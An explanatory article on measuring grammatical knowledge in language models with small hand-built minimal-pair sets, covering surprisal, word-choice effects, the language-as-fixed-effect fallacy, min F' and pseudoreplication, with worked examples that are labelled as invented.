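# Comparing language models on small hand-built sentence sets: item variability, mixed-effects models and honest reporting

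## What does an experiment with a small sentence set measure?

A language model is a computer program that gives a probability to each word that could come next in a text. It learns from very large collections of writing, not from explicit grammar rules, so linguists and computer scientists have to find out by experiment which rules it follows. A common experiment borrows its design from psycholinguistics, the laboratory study of how people understand and produce language. The researcher writes a dozen or a few dozen sentences in closely matched versions, scores every version with the model, and compares the scores across versions, with another model's scores, or with data from people. Researchers draw large conclusions from these comparisons, for instance about whether a program can learn syntax (the rules for combining words into sentences) from text alone.

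### One experiment from start to finish

An English verb agrees with its subject even when another noun is closer to it, so the correct form is "the keys to the cabinet are", not "the keys to the cabinet is". To test whether a language model follows this rule of subject-verb agreement, a researcher might write eight beginnings like "the keys to the cabinet", each with a plural subject and a singular noun just before the verb. Each beginning is an item, a sentence frame that appears in several versions, called conditions (here "are" and "is"). Two sentences that differ only in the feature under test form a minimal pair.

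The researcher feeds each frame to the language model and reads off the probability of each verb. Probabilities of long strings become unmanageably small, so it is usual to convert them into surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability, in bits:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | the words before it)

Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet" the language model gives "are" a probability of 0.25 and "is" a probability of 0.03125. Since 0.25 is ½ × ½, "are" has a surprisal of 2 bits. Since 0.03125 is 1/32, or ½ multiplied by itself five times, "is" has a surprisal of 5 bits. The difference is 3 bits, which means that "are" is 2³ = 8 times as probable. Made-up values for all eight frames might look like this:

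| Frame | "are" (bits) | "is" (bits) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| The letters from the lawyer | 1.5 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| The paintings in the hallway | 2.2 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| The results of the survey | 3.4 | 2.4 | −1.0 |
| The windows of the house | 2.6 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| The members of the committee | 2.9 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| The roads near the village | 1.8 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
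| The effects of the drug | 3.3 | 2.8 | −0.5 |

The average difference is 2.0 bits in favour of the grammatical verb. A researcher could also report accuracy, the share of frames where the grammatical version has the lower surprisal, which is six out of eight, or 75%. Accuracy ignores the size of each difference, so a difference of half a bit counts as much as one of five bits.

Many designs have more than two conditions. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) used sentences such as "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home". Readers first take "kicked" for the main verb and stumble at "found". Replacing "kicked" with "forgotten" prevents this misreading, and so does writing "who was kicked". Combining the two changes gives four versions of each item. The item counts as a success only if each change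 lowers the surprisal of "found" and "forgotten" lowers it less when "who was" is present. The paper's test suites typically have 20 to 30 items each.

### Reading probabilities or asking a question

In the agreement example the researcher scores a single word, but could also score the whole sentence by adding up the surprisal of its words. The words before the verb are the same in both versions and cancel out, so the whole-sentence difference is the difference at the verb plus any difference the verb causes in the surprisal of later words. Whole-sentence scoring also handles contrasts that a choice between two next words cannot capture. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, give the pair "No students have ever lived here" and "Most students have ever lived here". These sentences already differ at the first word, but the error depends on "ever",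 three words later.

Researchers can also score sentences by prompting the language model to say which is better English, or whether a given sentence is acceptable. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) notes a growing trend towards such prompts. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared prompting with reading probabilities directly on six language models of the GPT-3 generation. Reading probabilities gave generally better or similar results, and the two methods agreed less as the prompts became less like plain next-word prediction. They attribute this to prompts testing both whether the language model follows the rule and whether it can report on a sentence. A poor result from prompting therefore does not show that the rule is missing. The gap may be different for the much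 stronger systems of 2026, and for many of them outsiders cannot check it. Hu and Levy already complained that commercial providers were withdrawing access to probabilities.

*Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026) combines the two approaches. The prompt gives a rating scale, and the researcher measures the surprisal of each number on it instead of having the model generate an answer.

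### What the difference reflects

A probability is not a grammaticality score, and the case for minimal pairs depends on how the two relate. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, treat a sentence as the product of a message m, which a writer may express with or without a grammatical error (g):

P(sentence) = Σ P(sentence | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m), summed over all m and g

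Let P(m) be the probability of a message m, ε the small chance of an error, and K the number of different errors that could occur. The grammatical version of the message then has a probability of about P(m)(1 − ε), and a version with one particular error has a probability of about P(m)·ε(1 − ε)/K. Dividing the first by the second cancels P(m) and gives K/ε. As long as both versions carry the same message, the ratio depends only on the error, not on how common the message is.

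Without that match, the comparison is not a reliable test of grammar. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, assigns a higher surprisal to the grammatical "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". Hu and colleagues attribute this to the message, since people seldom write about several moons.

Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, raise the same point as an objection. They built 50 frames in five versions each and ran them through eight language models. In one frame, John craves a glass of "cold water", "cold beer", "water cold", "cold tears" or "cold laptops". If surprisal tracked grammar, the scrambled "water cold" type should have stood out. But its surprisal was statistically indistinguishable from that of the "cold tears" type in seven of the eight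 models, and the "cold laptops" type scored even higher in all eight. Leivada and colleagues conclude that probability differences alone cannot reveal syntactic knowledge.

The experiment shows that a rise in surprisal alone is not enough to identify a grammatical error. It is weaker evidence against minimal pairs, because "cold water" and "cold laptops" convey different messages, and the formula above predicts a large difference there too. A difference in bits is therefore informative only to the extent that the two versions are matched. Real frames are never perfectly matched, and the chance of an error differs between phrases, so the eight frames in the table give eight different answers. This spread between items, beyond what the tested feature explains, is called item variability.

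### Where the sentences come from

The first targeted tests of neural networks drew mainly on running text. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) took about 1.35 million agreement problems from Wikipedia and trained a network to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. It was wrong in only 0.83% of the test cases, but most of those were easy because the nouns before the verb usually indicate the right answer. With four misleading nouns between the subject and the verb, the error rate rose to 17.6%. To examine how the network worked, they wrote 80 sentences of their own, using ten sets of words in every combination of singular and plural for two patterns, "The toy(s) of the boy(s)" and "The toy(s) that the boy(s)".

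Marvin and Linzen used templates instead of natural text because difficult constructions are rare in natural text, finding them requires accurate grammatical annotation, and natural sentences differ in too many ways at once. A template is a pattern with slots, such as "the" + noun + verb, and a program fills the slots with every combination from short word lists. This produced about 350,000 pairs. But with templates, the number of sentences grows much faster than the number of different words. Ten nouns and ten verbs make 100 pairs, all drawn from the same 20 words.

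*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) expanded the method into a benchmark, a shared test on which many groups can report scores. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each and a vocabulary of over 3,000 items, compared with fewer than 200 in Marvin and Linzen's set. Filling templates with random words occasionally produces oddities like "Sam ran around some glaciers", but these do little harm because both sentences in the pair are equally odd. Warstadt and colleagues say only that they assume 1,000 pairs are enough to limit random noise. Newer template sets are often smaller. PoSH-Bench, a 2026 benchmark, has 500 pairs in each of nine categories (*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, 2026), and *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) uses 100 pairs per phenomenon for each language it tests.

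Researchers still write small sets by hand because a person can match versions more closely than a template can and can write constructions that rarely occur in a corpus. They can also reuse materials from human experiments. Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects*, ran language models through controlled experiments like those psycholinguists run on people. Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, used sentences from human experiments to test BERT, a Google language model that fills in a hidden word. One of her sets has 34 items, after she removed 6 of the original 40 because BERT could not produce the expected word as a single unit. Another has 72 sentences built from 18 subject nouns, as in "A robin is not a bird". Ettinger acknowledges that the sets are small but argues that they are valuable because they were carefully designed and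 had each already produced informative results with people.

It is hard to say how common such sets are. The broadest survey, *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), covers 337 articles, with 1,015 results, on syntax in transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Only 42 of the articles used benchmarks. The rest used other material, including natural text, and 69% of all the articles tested only English. Studies that judge a language model by its outputs mostly used controlled sentences, many of them adapted from psycholinguistics. Graichen and colleagues recorded whether materials were controlled or natural but not how many sentences each study used, so we can't tell from the survey how much of the evidence on syntax comes from a few dozen items. Many articles also left out basic details, and only 11 of the 25 with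 usable BLiMP scores gave results by category.

### The statistics of eight frames

The eight differences in the table average 2.0 bits, but eight other frames would give a somewhat different average. The standard error estimates how much the average would vary from one set of eight frames to the next. It is the standard deviation of the differences (roughly, how far a single frame's difference typically lies from the average) divided by the square root of the number of frames, which here is 2.15/√8, or 0.76 bits.

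The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the standard error, is the range of true averages that fits the data reasonably well. For eight frames it extends about 2.4 standard errors either side of the average, so here it runs from 0.2 to 3.8 bits. If many researchers repeated the study and each computed an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true average. The p-value is the probability that a set of eight frames would show an average at least this far from zero if the true average difference were zero. In the example it is about 0.034. By convention, a result with p below 0.05 counts as significant.

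When the true effect is zero, a researcher who uses the 0.05 threshold has a 5% chance of declaring an effect anyway, which is called a Type I error. A study can also miss an effect that exists. Power is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size. If the true average were 2 bits and frames varied as much as these do, a study with eight frames would find a significant difference about 60% of the time. If the true average were 1 bit, it would do so only about 20% of the time.

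Results on published sets are similarly uncertain. On the test with 34 items, the larger of two BERT versions guessed the expected word in 12 sentences (35.3%) and the smaller in 8 (23.5%). Ettinger writes that the larger one "soundly outperforms" the other. But the standard error of the larger version's score is about 8 percentage points, so its 95% interval is roughly 19% to 51%, which includes the smaller version's score. The fair comparison is sentence by sentence, since both versions answered the same questions, but a lead of four sentences is weak evidence that the larger version is soundly better.

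### Three claims

A sentence set can support a claim about its own sentences. A fixed language model assigns the same probabilities on every run, so the average difference for these eight frames is 2.0 bits, and stating this requires no significance test.

Most papers make claims about sentences like the ones they tested, for example that the language model follows the agreement rule across intervening nouns in general. For such a claim, the frames are a sample, and the standard error matters because it accounts for the variation between frames. Some analyses model this variation with a random effect, which treats each item's deviation from the average as a draw from a distribution. The calculation assumes that the frames are independent draws from the sentences the claim is about. But hand-written frames are not a random sample, and eight frames that share a noun are not independent.

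Comparing a language model with people adds another sample, the people themselves. Marvin and Linzen showed online participants the same pairs that the language models received and asked which sentence was more acceptable. They did not treat the human scores as a ceiling, because people make agreement errors too. On BLiMP, individual people scored 88.6% and GPT-2 scored 81.5%. GPT-2's score comes from all 67,000 pairs, but the human score comes from 20 raters who judged five pairs from each of the 67 sets, 335 pairs in all. Even in this large benchmark, the comparison with people therefore depends on a small set of sentences.

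## How much can a result depend on which words were chosen?

Suppose a researcher writes twelve items to test a grammatical rule. The following differences in surprisal between the ungrammatical and the grammatical version of each item, in bits, are invented:

4.1, 0.3, 2.2, −1.0, 5.6, 0.8, −0.4, 1.9, 3.0, −2.1, 0.6, 3.0

The average is 1.5 bits, the standard deviation is 2.22 and the standard error is 0.64. Dividing the average by its standard error gives the t statistic, written t(11) = 2.34, where 11 is the number of items minus one. The p-value is about .04, so the difference counts as significant.

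Without the item that scored 5.6, the average falls to 1.13 bits, t(10) is 1.97 and p rises to about .08, so the result is no longer significant. Removing any one of the six items with the largest differences pushes p above .05, and removing the −2.1 item instead lowers it to about .013.

None of this is a reason to delete an item. If the 5.6-bit sentence is well formed, it is as good evidence as the others, and dropping it moved the average by only 0.37 bits, a little more than half a standard error. But twelve items this variable give a very imprecise estimate of the average (the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 2.9 bits), so one sentence can decide whether the result is significant. Another researcher would write twelve different sentences, which is a bigger change than dropping one.

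### Measured differences between words

Real language models have shown differences between words at least as large as those in the example. Marvin and Linzen found an early case when they used their template set to test small recurrent networks, a type that transformers have since replaced. They had trained the networks on 90 million words of Wikipedia. On sentences like "The senators embarrassed themselves", one network was right every time with "himself" and "themselves" but only 49% of the time with "herself", which is no better than guessing.

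Another of their networks averaged 94% on simple agreement pairs like "The author laughs" and "The author laugh". It scored 100% on "is" and "are" but 60% on "swims". The word list raised the average, because four of its seven verb phrases for human subjects used "is" or "are" (as in "is tall"). The other three verbs must have averaged about 86%. Marvin and Linzen point out that if a network has a fully abstract grasp of agreement, its accuracy should not depend on the words.

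Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, measured how much a short verb list can distort a score. They kept the sentence frames from Marvin and Linzen's set and from BLiMP but replaced the few hand-picked verbs with about 1,000 others. They tested two versions of BERT, a related language model called RoBERTa, and the largest GPT-2, for which the list had 1,265 verbs. GPT-2's accuracy changed as follows:

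| Frames | Example | Hand-picked verbs | 1,265 verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | The author laughs | 100% | 86% |
| Inside a "that"-type clause | The bankers knew the officer smiles | 89% | 65% |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The farmer near the parents smiles | 96% | 76% |
| Across an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love swims | 99% | 89% |
| BLiMP agreement frames | various | 91% | 75% |

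Part of the drop in the first two rows may come from ambiguity rather than grammatical failure. GPT-2 reads only from left to right, and "The officer experience" could be the start of "The officer experience is overwhelming", so the plural-looking form is not yet an error. BERT reads the whole sentence, yet one version of it still fell from 89% to 67% on the frames in the second row. For a few constructions, the longer list made almost no difference.

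A short verb list can also make a language model look worse than it is. For the frame "The senators that the skater ___ are young", the hand-picked verbs were "like", "hate" and "love". BERT got one of the three wrong, giving "like" a higher probability than "likes". Yet the verbs it rated most probable there, such as "meets" and "encounters", were all in the correct form. Newman and colleagues conclude that whether a language model can conjugate any verb is a separate question from whether the verbs it would actually produce are correct. Testing a few hand-picked verbs is not enough to answer either question.

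Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, studied sentences that linguists had written by hand rather than by filling templates. The sentences cover 519 types from a syntax textbook and a leading journal, with eight sentences per type that share a structure but use different words. The researchers converted human and model scores to a common scale, in units of standard deviation, and measured the spread within each group of eight. The spread averaged 0.29 for human judgements and between 0.45 and 0.55 for the neural language models.

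The comparison favours people somewhat. The human score for each sentence is an average over many participants, which smooths out individual quirks. The language models' scores are for single sentences, so they also reflect how common the words are. Comparing two matched versions of each sentence would cancel much of that effect. A much simpler program that only counts three-word sequences had a spread of 0.33, close to the human figure, but this rose to 0.60 when the researchers used a different scoring formula. A small spread is therefore not a sign of human-like grammar. The result does show that a language model can give quite different scores to eight sentences with the same structure, and that people's judgements are a poor guide to how much those scores will differ.

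Word choice can also change results on tasks other than grammar. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, asked GPT-4 to count how often a word appeared in a list made of two words repeated in random order. With 20-item lists of "mango" and "peach", it was right in 48.2% of 500 trials. With "airedale" and "aspidistra", it was right in 29.6%. Putting the mango and peach list before the question instead of after it raised accuracy to 76.2%.

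With 500 trials, the usual margin of error on the first figure is about 4 points either way, so chance in drawing the lists cannot explain these gaps. That margin accounts only for the random order of the words, not for the choice of words or the wording of the prompt, which the researcher also picks from many possibilities. Ball and colleagues connect this to the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, psycholinguists' term for treating the words in an experiment as if any others would have given the same result. But they tried only one alternative pair of words, so the experiment can't show whether a gap of 19 points is typical. For lists of ten items, the two pairs gave almost the same accuracy, 89.0% and 91.2%.

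### Why some words are harder than others

Marvin and Linzen suggested two causes, word frequency and gender bias. "Herself" is rarer than "himself", and "swims" is rarer than "is", so the networks had fewer examples to learn from. Gender bias would make a link between "herself" and a noun like "surgeon" less probable. Later evidence on frequency was mixed. In *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models*, Yu, Sie and colleagues (2020) found that some nouns gave better results than others across several grammatical tasks and language models, but that a noun's frequency, over a 10,000-fold range, did not predict which ones. For verbs, Newman and colleagues found that the verb's probability in the particular sentence matters. On one construction, BERT scored over 94% on the more probable verbs and under 80% on the least probable ones.

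In the most direct test, *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) regenerated all 67 sets of BLiMP three times, with common, rare and very rare words. The common words occur roughly 3 to 300 times per million words of text, and the very rare ones 16 to 160 times per billion. The effect of rarity depended on the construction. Models' accuracy on agreement held up well with rarer words, and sometimes improved, because the endings that matter are visible in the sentence.

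Accuracy fell where the right answer depended on knowing something about a particular word. To see that "Splicers weren't readjusted" is acceptable and "Splicers weren't flounced" is not, a language model must know that "flounce" does not take an object. To see that "Every songster imagines a bhikkhuni edifies herself" is acceptable, it must know that a bhikkhuni, a Buddhist nun, is a woman. When White and Arase asked six language models whether such sentences were acceptable, accuracy dropped by 15 points on passives like the first example and 18 points on reflexives like the second. This may partly explain why Yu and colleagues, who tested agreement as well as reflexives, found no effect of frequency.

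Some of the drop comes from the sentences themselves. Three native speakers judged 720 of the pairs. On the constructions where the language models got worse, the speakers chose the intended sentence 97.7% of the time with common words and 87.7% with very rare ones. They also answered "can't decide" twice as often with the rare words, mostly because they did not know them. When White and Arase kept only the pairs on which at least two of the three speakers chose the intended sentence, the models' drop on these constructions shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points.

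Rare words also increase the number of tokens in a sentence. Language models read text as tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. White and Arase's sentences had just under eight words in every frequency band, but averaged 9.7 tokens with common words and 14.0 with very rare ones. This matters most when the two sentences in a pair have different numbers of tokens, because the longer one has more surprisals to add up. In *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024), such differences biased scores based on sentence probabilities. They had much less effect when the model was asked whether each sentence was acceptable and the probabilities of "Yes" were compared.

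Tokenisation does not explain the effect of rarity, however. When White and Arase compared only common and very rare pairs of nearly the same length in tokens, the average drop in accuracy grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points. The check is rough because only about a third of the pairs could be matched. Tokenisation can also limit which words researchers can test. Newman and colleagues started with 3,562 verbs but could use only those whose singular and plural forms were both single tokens, which left out many rare verbs.

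Plausibility is harder to separate from the other factors. Hu and colleagues provide some support for Warstadt and colleagues' defence of the odd sentences in BLiMP. The log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were strongly correlated, and the correlation weakened as the sentences differed more in meaning, so much of the effect of oddity cancels out in a well-matched pair. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues object that oddity could still interact with the rule under test. Lasri, Seminck and colleagues (2022) found such an interaction in *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences*. BERT and people both made more agreement errors on nonsensical sentences than on sensible ones, especially when a noun of the opposite number came between the subject and the verb, and the effect was stronger for BERT.

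The effect of plausibility looks small in newer language models. White and Arase counted how often the word combinations in their sentences, such as a verb with its object, occur in a large corpus of American English. Within the same construction and frequency band, the language models scored 75.8% on the quarter of pairs with the least familiar combinations and 78.0% on the quarter with the most familiar.

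Finally, a language model may rely on phrases that are common in its training text. Marvin and Linzen included a simple program that only counts sequences of up to five words. On pairs like "No students have ever lived here" and "Most students have ever lived here", it chose correctly only 6% of the time, apparently because "no students" is a rarer phrase than "most students". It scored 60% on a longer version of the test because the common phrases there happened to be in the grammatical sentence, so neither score measures knowledge of grammar.

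Neural language models can depend on familiar combinations too. Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Does BERT really agree?*, used nonsensical sentences to break up the usual combinations. BERT still handled agreement in simple frames, but its performance depended on the particular words once a single misleading noun came between subject and verb. *Collocational bootstrapping* (2026) reports a more controlled experiment that varied how strongly the training text tied particular subjects to particular verbs. When the ties were very strong, the networks learned the pairings and did not generalise well to subjects and verbs that had not occurred together.

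Familiar phrases can also make an item harder. White and Arase give the example "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has incorporated some takeovers", where the wrong form, "have", follows naturally from "sergeants". In the very rare version, "This gamine who had homogenized most zombis has whopped some galangals", the wrong form does not complete a familiar phrase. Such misleading nouns lowered the language models' accuracy by about 24 points with common words and 17 with very rare ones. A researcher who uses only common words as a precaution can therefore introduce a different problem.

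### Has the sensitivity shrunk?

Most of these experiments used language models that are now old, so their results are weak evidence about current ones. White and Arase tested seven base models (models without later training to follow instructions) from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Gemma 4 (2026) families. Replacing common words with very rare ones lowered the models' overall accuracy by only 0.6 to 2.6 points. Larger models were not consistently less sensitive to this change. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 had the largest drop, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had the smallest.

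But just replacing the words had a similar effect. Six of the seven language models scored lower on the regenerated set with common words than on the original BLiMP, with a median drop of 1.6 points. White and Arase had also changed the program that generates the sentences, so not all of the drop is due to the words.

The size of the effect also depends on how the researcher scores the sentences. For one construction, in which a verb appears without its object, very rare words lowered accuracy by 1.6 points when White and Arase compared sentence probabilities and by 14.4 points when they asked for a yes-or-no answer. Comparing probabilities gave the smaller drop, but with common words its accuracy was already 20 points lower than that of the yes-or-no method.

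Counting shows much less improvement. In *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026) followed up the work of Ball and colleagues with four language models from 2025 or shortly before. They asked the models to count the items in lists that each contained one kind of item: addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers or symbols. The gap between the best and worst kinds was 41 percentage points for OpenAI's o3, 24 for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 for Kimi K2.

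Even if all six kinds of item were equally hard, the best of the six scores would be above the worst by chance. With 80 questions for each kind, chance alone can produce an average gap of up to about 14 points. The gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are therefore weak evidence of a real difference, but the gap for o3 is far too large to be chance.

Ríos-García and colleagues also checked whether long items such as chemical names were harder only because they take up more tokens. When every kind of list had the same number of tokens, gaps of more than 25 points remained in all four language models. Stating in the prompt which separator divided the items made little difference for o3 and Claude. Letting the language models use a Python tool, which could count the items exactly, raised accuracy but widened the gap. Stronger language models have since replaced all four and may do better.

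The average effects in White and Arase's study are modest, but scores on a small hand-built set can vary much more. Each average covers 67,000 pairs, so easy and hard items balance out. Suppose a language model gets 77% of pairs right on one construction, close to the overall accuracy in that study. If two researchers each drew 20 pairs at random from that construction, the model's scores on the two sets would differ by about 11 points on average, several times the overall effect of replacing common words with very rare ones.

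## Why can a significant result fail on new sentences?

The meaning of a p-value depends on what counts as the sample. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers who studied how people read and remember words usually treated the participants as a sample and the words as fixed. A significant result was evidence that other people would show the same difference on the same words, but not that the difference would appear with other words.

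In 1964 the psycholinguist Edmund Coleman argued that many studies of language have little scientific point if their conclusions apply only to the words in the experiment. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) quotes the passage. Herbert Clark made the argument famous in 1973 and named the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. The fallacy is to treat a few chosen words as a fixed effect, which is a quantity that stays the same in every repetition of a study. On how many researchers committed it, Clark wrote, "The answer, sad to say, is almost everyone," as quoted in the Dutch journal *Tijdschrift voor Taalbeheersing*.

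Clark illustrated the problem with two imaginary researchers who test the same hypothesis about nouns and verbs using different words. Both find a significant difference, but in opposite directions. Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno (2025) retell the example in *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs* and explain that each researcher treated a set of 20 words as if it were the entire population.

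### How two researchers can reach opposite results

Suppose that people on average read nouns and verbs equally fast, but that reading times vary between words in each category with a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds (ms). Each researcher picks ten nouns and ten verbs. The average for ten words typically differs from the average for their category by 30/√10, or 9.5 ms. The difference between the ten nouns and the ten verbs is therefore typically about √(9.5² + 9.5²) = 13.4 ms in either direction, although the true difference is zero.

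Now 50 people read the 20 words. If the chosen nouns happen to be easy, they are easy for everybody, so the whole group shows the same false difference. The researcher calculates each person's noun–verb difference and tests whether the 50 differences average zero. If they have a standard deviation of 49 ms, the standard error is 49/√50 = 6.9 ms, and any average beyond about 14 ms in either direction counts as significant. The choice of words alone often produces a difference that large, so the researcher will declare an effect in about 36% of such studies instead of the intended 5%.

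Testing more people makes the problem worse. With 500 participants, the standard error falls to 2.2 ms, any average difference beyond 4.3 ms counts as significant, and the Type I error rate rises to about 75%. If two researchers each tested 500 people on their own 20 words, they would get significant results in opposite directions about 28% of the time. Extra participants make the estimate more precise for those particular nouns and verbs, but the researchers want to know about nouns and verbs in general.

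Research on child witnesses ran into this problem. *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (Wells and Windschitl, 1999) describes studies in which mock jurors watched a child or an adult give the same scripted testimony. Some found that jurors believed children less than adults, some found no difference, and some found that jurors believed six- to eight-year-olds more. But each study had filmed only one or two children and one or two adults. When Wells and two colleagues filmed 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, credibility varied much more within each age group than between the groups. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult.

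Wells and Windschitl say that a study with one example per category has an effective sample size of one, however many people take part. They surveyed 226 psychology students and faculty, and most missed this flaw in a made-up study unless the description made it obvious. For example, one description made it obvious by saying that passers-by helped "Frank Miller" more than "Judy Tendore", instead of saying that they helped the man more than the woman.

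### Testing participants and items

Clark's solution started from two separate tests. With two conditions, each test gives an F statistic equal to the squared t statistic, which is the squared average difference (d²) divided by its squared standard error.

- For F1, the by-participant test, the researcher averages over the items to get one difference per participant. The standard error comes from the spread between participants.
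- For F2, the by-item test, the researcher averages over the participants to get one difference per item. The standard error comes from the spread between items.

A significant F1 supports the claim that new participants would show the difference on the same items. A significant F2 supports the claim that the same participants would show it on new items. Most researchers want to generalise to new participants and new items at once, and neither test alone supports that. Clark proposed a statistic that covers both, and Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) note that its simplest form combines the two tests:

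min F′ = F1·F2 / (F1 + F2)

If SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors from the two tests, then F1 = d²/SE₁² and F2 = d²/SE₂², and the formula simplifies to

min F′ = d² / (SE₁² + SE₂²)

Min F′ adds the uncertainty from the choice of participants to that from the choice of items. Suppose 30 people read 20 items in both conditions, with F1 = 7 and F2 = 5. Both tests are significant, with p-values of about .013 and .038. But min F′ is 35/12 ≈ 2.9, with a p-value of about .095, so the evidence that the difference would hold for new people reading new items falls short of the usual threshold.

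For decades, many psycholinguists accepted a result if F1 and F2 were both significant. *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (2012), a post on the blog Psychological Statistics, explains why this is not enough, and Westfall and colleagues note that it does not keep the Type I error rate at the intended level.

The alternative, min F′, can be too conservative, meaning that it misses real effects. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson (1976) simulated experiments and found that the error rate of F1 or F2 alone could be at least ten times the intended one. They also found that min F′ was very conservative when items varied little or when the effect varied little between participants. This is because random noise in single responses contributes to both standard errors in the formula above, so min F′ counts it twice.

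Some critics thought Clark's warning did not apply to well-matched materials. Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, argued that F1 is the correct test when researchers match their items or counterbalance them (use each item in every condition across the experiment). A hard word then slows readers equally in both conditions, so its difficulty cancels out.

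Minimal pairs have the same advantage. But matching removes only differences in overall difficulty between items, not differences in the size of their effects. The twelve invented items in the previous section were minimal pairs, and their differences still ranged from −2.1 to 5.6 bits. F1 is still a valid test of the hypothesis that the effect is zero for every item, but rejecting this hypothesis shows only that some items have an effect, not that the average over similar sentences differs from zero.

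### How much the error rate rises

Social psychologists have the same problem with photographs and descriptions of people. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, showed that ignoring the variation between these materials substantially biases the results. They recommended mixed-effects models, which are regressions that can treat both participants and items as samples in one analysis. According to Westfall and colleagues, this earlier work found Type I error rates that often exceeded 50% under realistic conditions. Wolsiefer, Westfall and Judd (2017) likewise warned that a significant result in a test of implicit attitudes may not hold with different but comparable words or pictures.

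Westfall and colleagues then examined 100 randomly selected brain imaging experiments. In 63 of them, the researchers should have treated their stimuli (the pictures, words or sounds they presented) as a sample. Westfall and colleagues knew of no such study that had treated both participants and stimuli as samples in the same analysis.

A reanalysis used data from 111 people who had looked at ten fearful faces, ten angry faces and three geometric shapes. The standard analysis allows people to differ but assumes that all the faces in a category produce the same response. Its results are given as z, the size of an effect divided by its uncertainty, and values beyond about 2 usually count as significant. In the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, it finds a stronger response to faces than to shapes (z = 26) and to angry faces than to fearful ones (z = 3.3).

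When Westfall and colleagues let each face have its own effect, the two values fell to 2.8 and 0.7. The estimated differences stayed about the same size but became much less certain. They repeated the comparison of faces and shapes in 100 brain regions. With the standard analysis, 59 regions passed a threshold of z = 3, but only two did with the new one. For angry and fearful faces, the number fell from 27 to none.

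These drops may overstate the effect of the faces. In many of the datasets, every participant saw the stimuli in the same order, so the analysis cannot separate the effect of a face from the effect of its position.

The drops in z were smallest when there were many stimuli. Modeling the variation between stimuli lowered the average z by only 4% in an arithmetic task that drew on more than 7,000 problems, but by 45% in a language task that presented the same six stimuli to nearly everyone. In simulations with 16 to 64 participants and 16 to 64 stimuli, the standard analysis had a Type I error rate as high as 65% at the .05 threshold. The error rate was highest with many participants and few stimuli, as in the noun and verb example.

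### Ten copies of twelve sentences

A researcher who tests a language model can make Clark's mistake without any participants, by treating repeated runs as if they were new evidence. Take the twelve items from the previous section, with their average difference of 1.5 bits and t(11) = 2.34. The researcher scores them ten times. A fixed language model gives the same probabilities every time, so the result is ten identical copies of twelve numbers. The researcher enters all 120 in a t-test:

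| | 12 items | 12 items scored ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Observations counted | 12 | 120 |
| Average difference (bits) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Standard error (bits) | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| t | 2.34 | 7.69 |
| p | .04 | less than one in a billion |
| 95% confidence interval (bits) | 0.1 to 2.9 | 1.1 to 1.9 |

The p-value falls from .04 to less than one in a billion, although the researcher has learned nothing new. Including k copies of each of n items multiplies t by √((kn − 1)/(n − 1)), so with enough copies any nonzero average becomes significant. Without the 5.6-bit item, the example was not significant (t(10) = 1.97), but scoring the remaining eleven items twice would raise t to 2.86 and lower p to about .01.

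Pseudoreplication means counting repeated measurements of the same unit as independent evidence. Few researchers would deliberately copy rows of data, but less obvious practices have the same effect. A language model that samples its answers at random may answer the same question differently on each run, but the answers still come from the same twelve questions. Rewording the prompt ten times also leaves the researcher with twelve items. So does testing ten versions of the same model, although that may support a claim about how the versions differ on these sentences. Templates that reuse a few verbs in thousands of sentences cause a milder version of the problem.

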